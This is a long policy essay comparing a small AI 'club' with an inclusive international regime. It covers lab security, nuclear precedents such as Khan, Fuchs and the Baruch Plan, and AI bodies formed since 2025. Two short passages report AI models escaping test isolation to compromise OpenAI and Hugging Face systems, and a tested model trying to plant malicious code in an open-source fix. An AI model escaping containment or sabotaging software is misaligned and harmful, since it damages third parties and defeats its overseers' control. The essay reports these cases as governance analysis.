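Defenders of a club expect a small group to guard model weights and research methods better than a large one. If they are right, an inclusive regime does worse on the comparative-benefit condition, because better protection of weights is one of the benefits they cite to justify a club. Adding even one country to a national project raises the same concern. Forethought lists harder information security among the drawbacks of its own nine-country coalition, compared with a purely American project, because more actors would take part.

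Membership, votes and access are separate, however, and most of the security objections apply to only one of them.

### How well companies protect their models now

The usual measure is a five-level scale that the American research institute RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, gives the definitions of the upper three:

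- Level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insider threats.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave the same assessment on the record. She said this is "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

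*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and the commentary adds that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

Recent security lapses were more basic. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In March, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

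Models can also break out by themselves, and this danger would be much the same whoever owned the laboratory. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

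Better protection is possible, but it could slow research. Rosen's list of measures includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Because these could slow its work, a company in a race has a reason to put them off that a laboratory without rivals would not have. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard for level 5, is at an early stage. Its first revision came out in May 2026.

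Therefore, neither an inclusive regime nor a club would be replacing a secure system. A club would probably hire the same companies and have to improve the same defences.

### More people and more sites

One objection to wider membership is that each new member may bring researchers, officials and perhaps a data centre, any of which could be the source of a leak. The danger depends on access, so a government that sends one delegate to a board adds much less risk than one that sends a hundred engineers.

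As an invented example, suppose each person with access to the weights independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. With 2,000 people, it is 63%. On these assumptions, a laboratory with fifty member states and 500 people with access would be less likely to have a leak than a single company with 2,000.

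The result changes if some of the staff work for a government that wants the weights, or are under pressure from one. If 50 of the 500 each had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 22% to 71%. That is a strong reason to be careful about who handles the weights, but not a reason to refuse a state a vote. It may justify refusing to let every member appoint its own engineers.

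Companies already rely on large numbers of outsiders. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50,000 people worked on human feedback for the company through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. These workers could converse with models but not copy the weights, so a developer can let many people use a model while far fewer are able to copy it. Anthropic also expects its defences to become harder to maintain as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. A shared laboratory with one or two sites might have fewer weak points than a company that relies on several such providers.

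Research methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain these methods. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but methods are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a useful idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts consulted for the study considered human spying and careless talk highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

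Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the part of the work they need. At the highest levels, this is combined with isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. This would be difficult for a multinational laboratory, because many governments would have to recognise one another's vetting and scientists from many countries would have to accept the restrictions. The club has an advantage here, because five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal already have arrangements for sharing secret intelligence.

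### Khan and Fuchs

Two nuclear leaks come up often in this debate, one from a multinational company and one from a project that admitted very few countries.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to develop gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. From 1972 to 1975 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked at FDO, a Urenco contractor in Amsterdam. An official Dutch inquiry could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. The inquiry's secret version stated more bluntly that Khan had been able to copy the 4M, then a very advanced centrifuge, according to the same source. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*,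 treat the theft as established and trace secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to it.

Pakistan was not a member of Urenco. A.Q. Khan got his access through a job at a contractor, so a rule admitting fewer states would not have stopped him, though better protection might have. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (2004), by the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, puts much of the blame on Urenco's weak security.

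The authorities may also have missed a chance to act. Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister in 1975, later said he was warned about Khan that year. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports Lubbers's claim that the CIA asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that the agency could follow him. If that is true, two friendly governments chose to risk leaving him free.

Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside a much more restricted project. He was a German physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis and become a British citizen. Britain cleared him for its atomic research in 1941, and from 1943 he worked in the United States on the Manhattan Project, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians. He joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and kept his cover for nine years, according to the Nuclear Museum. The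 University of Edinburgh repeats a common estimate that his information saved the Soviet Union at least a year. The Spectator reports that his biographer Frank Close thinks it formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project.

The Soviet Union was a wartime ally of both countries, but it had no membership, vote or authorised access. Excluding it did not protect the secret. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, it learned within days that Britain had decided to begin research on a bomb.

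The Fuchs case still offers some support for a small club. Fuchs had passed British vetting before he joined the American project, and each additional partner brought another screening process that the others had to trust. But some of the spies were Americans, including David Greenglass, and a purely American project would have had them too.

Two cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often projects leak. People remember these two because the leaks were so damaging, and they don't show how many other projects, large or small, kept their secrets. Both also involved designs that a rival had to understand and then build, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough hardware to run them. The cases do show that one person with access can be enough to cause a leak, and that the state that benefits may be one the project had excluded.

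### Votes without copies

A hostile government might join an inclusive regime to learn how to build its own AI systems, which is part of Belfield's case against a joint project with China. Membership would help such a government if it included a place on the research team and a copy of each model, but a treaty could give members a vote without giving them either.

Urenco later moved in this direction. By 2013, as Hibbs and Rengifo describe, a separate firm called the Enrichment Technology Company held all the centrifuge designs. Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of it and used its machines in their plants. The plants were "black boxes" whose operators could not see the technology they were running. Four governments were bound by treaty to keep the firm's shareholders from obtaining classified information beyond what safe operation required. The private German shareholders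 in Urenco had not challenged this kind of control.

A shared AI laboratory could follow the same pattern. Members would use test results and a written safety case to vote on whether to begin a training run, release a model or stop. A small vetted staff would handle the weights. Members' hospitals, companies and ministries would use the finished models through the laboratory's service and never hold a copy.

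A few American nuclear regulators received classified information under formal agreements about what was inside the black boxes, because they needed certain design details to judge whether a plant was safe. Delegates deciding on a dangerous training run might also need to know more than a summary contains. The laboratory could let a few experts trusted by the members examine the details and report back, though a suspicious government might not accept their word. The four governments behind the black boxes were close partners, and a regime open to rivals would find it harder to agree on who may see inside.

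Ordinary use of a model can also let other developers copy its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic thinks about 10,000 transcripts can be enough for a successful attempt, and describes its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion. This risk comes from access, so Forethought's club would face it too, because it would sell access to non-members in good standing under its draft treaty.

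A licensing agency has even less need for weights. Developers can keep the weights on their own machines while outsiders test the model through a controlled interface. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defence think tank, describes this as the normal form of access to closed models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British government researchers examine their models, safety filters and training data.

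Testing AI models can itself create security risks. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes Louise Marie Hurel, one of RUSI's authors, who warns that the dangers of outside access "remain poorly mapped". In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the model tried to hide malicious code in a bug fix for open-source software. The testers had switched off normal safeguards and allowed internet access, though they hadn't stolen anything. An agency could restrict such tests to a few well-protected sites and share the results with all its members, rather than let every national regulator run them.

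The agency might also improve security by making a particular RAND security level a condition of every licence. A club with only some developers as members could not set that minimum for the others. OpenAI has asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

### Seizing a data centre or leaving

A government could seize a data centre on its territory by sending in police or ordering the operator to hand over control. An inclusive laboratory could have a hundred voting members but keep its computers in three of them, and only those three could seize them this way. The project proposed in "Intelsat for AGI" would have half of its computing power in the United States, which concentrates the risk there.

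Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", splitting the encryption keys so that the model weights can be unlocked only if six of the nine founders agree. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that a set number of holders can rebuild it and a smaller number learn nothing. But chips must use the unlocked weights to run a model, so split keys protect stored copies much better than a model in daily use.

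Placing data centres in several countries prevents any one government from seizing all the computing power. It does less to protect the models' weights, because every site that runs a model normally needs a complete copy. A laboratory that mainly fears theft should therefore have fewer sites. One that is worried about both seizure and theft can spread out its data centres but run only older or less dangerous models at most of them.

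Shut-off controls would let other members stop a data centre after a state seizes it. If any one member can use the controls, a single hostile government or successful hacker can halt the whole project. If several members have to agree, the state that seized the data centre gains time to disconnect the controls. Wider membership makes it harder to choose between these rules if every member holds a control, but members could instead elect a few among them to hold the controls.

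| Safeguard | Main purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Split encryption keys | Stop one member from unlocking stored weights | Established cryptography, but only a proposal for weights shared by governments |
| Data centres in several countries | Stop one member from taking all the computing power | Companies use many sites; joint control by governments is a proposal |
| Shut-off controls held by several members | Stop a seized data centre from running | A proposal |
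| Approval by two people | Stop one employee from reaching the weights alone | In use at Anthropic |
| Vetting and compartmentalisation | Reduce spying and careless leaks | Basic forms are common practice; the strictest may need government help |
| Designs hidden from owners and operators | Separate ownership from technical knowledge | In use for centrifuges by 2013, but not for a shared AI laboratory |

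The security measures already in use protect a company against its own staff and outsiders. Measures to protect members against one another are mostly untested, and a club of nine would depend on them as much as a larger regime would. Even the measures already in use are hard to assess from outside. Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including the two-person rule, but the public version of its document redacts caveats to six of them without showing which.

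A member could also leave and take its knowledge with it. No safeguard can make researchers forget, although compartmentalisation limits how much each of them knows. The knowledge loses value as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state that left and made no further progress would, after two years, need about eight times as much computing power as the laboratory for the same performance. In practice the state would make some progress, and it might catch up if the laboratory had slowed down for safety.

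### Slower responses to an emergency

The objection to shared decisions is strongest when a response is needed within hours. Anthropic closed off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and twenty governments could hardly agree on what to do that quickly.

This problem comes from voting, and not every action needs a vote. The treaty could let the laboratory's director revoke access, isolate a system or halt a training run immediately, and have the members review the decision afterwards. It could also let a few members order a short pause that only a large majority could end early. A government might abuse that power to delay a project it disliked, which is a reason to limit the length of each pause.

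Some emergencies call for action rather than a halt. If criminals were attacking hospitals with a stolen model, the laboratory might want to release a stronger one to the defenders at once. Members could authorise certain responses in advance, but they could not foresee every case, and a wider membership would probably slow the response to those they missed. The coalition would also lose time, since releasing a model would be one of its major decisions, and only a project under one government avoids this delay.

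In practice, the delay may come before anyone has to decide. The contractors' route into Anthropic's models had been open for several weeks when the tip arrived. Urenco's members may have waited much longer to hear about Khan. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch government, after learning of the breach, had waited four years to tell Britain. According to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament, Thatcher neither confirmed nor disputed the four years, but said she had made her concern "very clear" to the Dutch prime minister.

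A host government may delay reporting a breach because it is embarrassed or wants to investigate quietly, and other members will suffer if it does. An AI treaty could require members to report serious incidents within hours and give staff a direct line to every member. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American model for this, the CRITIC system, which carries urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An international version would have to alert many governments, some of which might leak the warning.

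### The states left outside

All these objections concern what members might do, but excluded states can also steal, race or sabotage, and they may have more reason to. Fuchs justified his spying by arguing that nuclear science was too important for one side to own. Similarly, Anthropic expects that stealing its models' weights will become relatively more attractive as it makes the models harder to use anonymously or to distil. A club that cut whole countries off from frontier AI would create the same incentive on a larger scale.

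Hastings-Woodhouse advises even a purely American project to prepare for stolen model weights, attempted sabotage and threats of military action. A state with a share and a vote in a laboratory has less to gain from damaging it.

It is unclear how much membership would reduce a state's motive to steal. Governments spy on their allies, so a state might join and still steal. Soviet atomic espionage doesn't resolve the question, because nobody knows whether a share in the bomb project would have satisfied Stalin. The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek don't resolve it either, because companies copy their competitors for ordinary commercial reasons.

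The balance can be put in simple terms. The risk of theft by one state is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Joining may lower the first and raise the second. In these invented examples, membership reduces the chance of an attempt from 60% to 40%:

| Security of the weights | Risk if the state is excluded | Risk if it is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% × 70% = 42% | 40% × 90% = 36% |
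| Strong, and members have inside access | 60% × 5% = 3% | 40% × 15% = 6% |
| Strong, and members have votes but no inside access | 60% × 5% = 3% | 40% × 6% = 2.4% |

When security is weak, a capable state can probably steal the model weights from outside, so inside access helps it little. The leading companies are close to this position today, at roughly level 3. Giving members inside access adds serious risk only once defences are good enough to keep outsiders out. The security case for a small membership is therefore weakest now and would grow as protection improved, unless the regime kept voting rights separate from access to the weights.

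Dangerous weights can also spread without being stolen from the club. An excluded state with enough chips can train its own frontier model and guard it badly, or publish it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The club would have no control over those weights, however well it protected its own, whereas a licensing agency that included the state could require it to protect them.

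## What attempts at international control of nuclear technology show

The United States faced the problem of excluded rivals in 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs and expected other countries to build their own eventually. It proposed handing the technology to an international authority, but the negotiations failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that researchers tend to treat the failure as a warning. The lesson depends on why the negotiations failed, and there are several explanations.

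### Why the American planners rejected inspection alone

Five consultants to the State Department drew up the first detailed plan in early 1946. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, chaired the committee they advised, so their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that they first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that it could not provide security by itself.

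Their main reason was that a country needs much the same mines and plants for nuclear power as for bombs. If states kept these and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards for signs of bad faith. A state that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a strong motive to start a secret programme of its own.

Inspection also posed practical difficulties. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Yet few good scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work.

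The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and run the uranium mines and all plants that could produce material for bombs, and it would do its own research so that its staff stayed up to date. States could still operate less dangerous facilities under licence. Inspection would be much simpler because any state that opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it gave.

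The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The consultants thought a state that did so would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. Other countries would have that year to respond.

As part of the plan, the consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in a substance that would leave it usable in power stations but not readily usable in bombs. This was speculative even then and has not worked out, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

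### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. Most importantly, he called for swift and certain penalties for violations, which the permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were unworkable.

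The United States had itself insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter, because it would not let others order American forces into war. Removing the veto for atomic matters would also have achieved little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could act against it anyway, even by declaring war.

Baruch also weakened the proposal for international ownership. Mining companies had lobbied against it, and one member of Baruch's team objected that it violated the rights of private enterprise. The revised plan gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium, a vaguer term that left room for private and national mines.

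Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. States would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out how to check compliance afterwards.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that could make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
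| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | States and companies may run them under the Authority's control | States keep them |
| Penalties | None specified | Certain punishment, with no veto | National laws punish offenders, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage, with no date | The United States disposes of them once controls work, with no date | The United States destroys them within three months |

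The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic inspections, and Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

At the end of December 1946, the Commission voted on a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten of its twelve members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to stop the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

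### Would the Soviet Union have refused any plan?

There is strong evidence that Stalin was unlikely to accept international control of nuclear weapons. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally think Stalin was unlikely to agree to any form of international control, but caution that historians have studied Soviet policy much less than American policy.

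Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's bombs either. Stalin may have refused partly for that reason.

If Stalin would have rejected every plan, the United States could not have saved the negotiations by redesigning its own. In Lawford-Smith's terms, an inclusive regime would then have been infeasible for the United States acting alone, though the American and Soviet governments could have created one together. But the obstacle would have been one leader's policy, which might not have lasted. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

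### Did the United States expect a refusal?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. Shane Maddock, a historian they cite, argues that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that month. Acheson had warned one of Baruch's advisers that the Russians would not accept a system that relied mainly on inspection.

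However, the consultants who wrote the original plan seem to have believed in it. Baruch first wanted an even more ambitious treaty to abolish all weapons, but the secretary of state rejected the idea. Wu's less cynical explanation is that American officials concentrated on making a control system effective and gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. They also thought they could insist on their terms, because they expected the Soviet Union to need 5 to 25 years to build a bomb.

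This explanation fits more of the evidence than a deliberate ploy does, at least for the period before the plan reached the UN. On either account, the United States never offered an inclusive regime that its main rival could easily accept. The failure is therefore poor evidence that such a regime was infeasible, and better evidence that a leading country may be unwilling to offer one. Defenders of an AI club expect the same reluctance from Washington today.

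### Which side had to go first

The plan would have taken effect in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The United States could then have stopped the process with its bombs and factories intact. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

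The Soviet government also had reason to fear inspections, because a list of its atomic sites would have been useful for attacking them. American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in these years for using or threatening force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

The Soviet sequence would instead have exposed the United States, which had sent most of its soldiers home after the war while the Soviet Union kept a large army. Giving up the bomb early would have left the United States the weaker power. It also had to protect the secret of how few bombs it had. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed 196, when the real number was about seven.

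If the order of steps was the main obstacle, a better design might have succeeded, for example by having each side reveal or give up something of similar value at every stage. But this would have been very hard to arrange while only one side had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that, whatever the order of steps, monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal too much about the other. They doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

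They conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the failure, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have prevented it. This is persuasive for 1946, when Stalin's hostility, American overconfidence and the unequal starting point all worked against agreement. These three obstacles need not occur together again, so other inclusive regimes would not necessarily fail.

### The monopoly that followed

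The failed attempt seems to have done fairly little harm. Both countries' weapons programmes continued unhindered during the talks, so neither lost the option it would otherwise have chosen. There was some harm, for instance when the American secretary of state offended France by leaving it out of a December 1945 meeting in Moscow that discussed atomic control. But by the threshold worked out earlier, an attempt that leaves the fallback nearly intact can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

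The fallback, an American monopoly, lasted only until August 1949, despite secrecy and a covert effort to buy up the world's best uranium. Keeping it longer would probably have required war, but the United States had few bombs and did not know where to aim them, and an attack could have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

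An AI club that left out China would face a similar choice between tolerating a rival programme and trying to stop it by force. In 1946 the realistic alternative to international control was a brief monopoly followed by an arms race, so it is unfair to compare international control with a permanent monopoly.

### Nuclear fuel from 2003 to Kazakhstan

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the idea of shared ownership in a narrower form. He proposed that countries enrich uranium and separate plutonium for civilian use only in plants under multinational control. Those two steps bring a civilian nuclear programme closest to a weapon. The restriction would have covered countries that already had such plants as well as newcomers.

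In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed an arrangement closer to a club, in which exporters would refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Countries that gave up these technologies would get reliable access to fuel for their power stations.

Many of the countries that were supposed to benefit objected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and they feared that an offer of guaranteed fuel would become pressure to give up part of that right. Countries with enrichment plants would keep them, and everyone else would depend on those countries for fuel. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa, which had uranium or enrichment ambitions, were among the most sceptical. Even countries with no plans to enrich uranium had reason to keep the option open.

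The proposal that succeeded was much more modest. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million for a reserve of reactor fuel owned by the IAEA, on condition that governments contributed $100 million more. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, including those of Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. The storage site in Kazakhstan opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It can hold up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. A country that meets the IAEA's safeguards conditions can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for political reasons, and does not have to promise never to enrich uranium itself.

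Dropping that promise probably made agreement possible, but it also meant that the bank put no national enrichment plant under international control. Forethought's draft treaty for AI would offer non-members a bargain much like Bush's. The fuel dispute suggests that many states would resist such a bargain even if they had no prospect of training a frontier model. An inclusive laboratory that required every member to give up national development, as MAGIC would, might meet the same resistance, but its supporters could at least reply that the leading states were giving up theirs too.

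### Where the comparison with AI holds

The same AI chips and methods can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, and this dual use is what troubled the consultants most about nuclear technology. Their argument about expertise also applies to AI. An inspectorate that does no frontier research may not recognise a new way of training dangerous models, which is a reason to give a licensing agency some research capacity.

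Inspection has worked better than expected. The IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants for decades, although it has not stopped every government that wanted a bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That favours a licensing agency over MAGIC. But existing institutions are limited evidence of what would work for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which borrows from several older treaties, acknowledges that precedents show such mechanisms can be set up but do not guarantee that they would achieve their aims.

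ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the Baruch Plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even for humanity's benefit. This describes Gromyko's stated objections well but leaves out the plan's unequal terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That criticism applies more directly to a club led by the United States than to an inclusive regime, though an international laboratory or agency could fail in the same way if its first stage froze everyone else's progress but let American companies continue.

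### Where it breaks down

**Private developers.** Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies build most frontier AI. An AI treaty would therefore have to bind firms whose investors expect a profit. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that organisations like the UN are often poorly suited to direct participation by private companies, and often strongly oppose it. This is a difference of degree, because mining companies helped to weaken plans for international ownership in 1946, when uranium was worth far less than AI is now.

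AI model weights are harder to control than uranium because they can be copied. An international authority could take possession of every official copy and still miss a stolen one. Other states would also have much less warning. The plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on a gap of about a year between a state seizing a plant and having a dangerous stock of bombs, but a state that seized a data centre with unlocked weights could use the model immediately. The plan suits large training runs better, because these take weeks or months and other states might have time to respond.

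Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and in some ways they are easier to control. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas uranium turned up after 1946 in places where nobody had expected it. Satellites can now find most large data centres, so a first declaration of sites would reveal less than the Soviet Union's would have, and Wallace's objection would be weaker today. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judge that nuclear activities are still easier to verify than AI, and chips have so many ordinary uses that restricting them would disrupt far more of the economy. Close inspection could still expose secrets.

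In 1946 one country had the bomb and its main rival was three years away. Today the gap between American and Chinese AI is much narrower. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power between the United States and the Soviet Union among the changes that might have made an agreement possible, because the two sides could then have exchanged similar concessions. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while there is no obvious point where a further lead in AI stops being useful. Two nearly equal rivals could agree to stop at the same time, but each would have more to fear from the other's cheating.

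## What governments have been willing to join since 2025

Since 2025, governments have joined several new international AI bodies and signed several statements, which give some evidence of what they would accept from an inclusive regime. None of these arrangements limits frontier development, and the United States and China have not agreed to slow it together.

| Arrangement | Who joined | Who stayed out | What members took on | Bearing on frontier development |
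|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Nobody is shut out | Nothing binding | Evidence and discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding countries | The US and most of Europe | General cooperation | No known limits |
| Finland–Norway call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India | Nothing binding | Asks for mandatory testing before release |
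| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | All other states | Talks and a channel for incidents | Risks and incidents, not training |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 governments at launch, 18 two weeks later | The US and China at launch | Voluntary commitments | Shared testing methods and published results |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Governments, companies and researchers | No membership | Nothing binding | Calls for talks on a global framework |

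### The UN panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the appointment of the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

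allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres later noted that 111 of the governments in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That is more than half of the UN's 193 members. The Dialogue lets them speak but doesn't give them a vote on what developers build.

No state has so far had to give anything up to take part in the two bodies, but Guterres hopes they will lead to something stronger. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that governments should use them to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

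*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examines international cooperation on AI up to mid-2025. Governments added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new forums for it, often with companies and campaigners taking part. But the resulting commitments were soft law, meaning promises without legal force, and states kept the decisive say over what to negotiate and what to carry out.

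### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These countries account for 28 of the 29 founders, so at most one founder other than Cuba is from western Europe or North America.

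The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua does not report any duty to license developers, admit inspectors or limit training. A government could therefore join without changing what its companies do, and most of the founders have no frontier developer to restrict.

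Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare the organisation with 14 other AI bodies, laws and declarations. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their draft dates from June 2026, a month before the signing. They read each body's public documents and scored it in three ways:

- Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body that any state may join.
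- Formal organisation runs from 0 to 5. A body earns a point for each of these that it has: a published charter, permanent staff, its own funding, rules for taking votes and a clear list of members.
- Orientation is the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus the emphasis on rights and safety.

| Body or instrument | Breadth | Formal organisation |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | 1 |
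| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 1.00 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | 3 |
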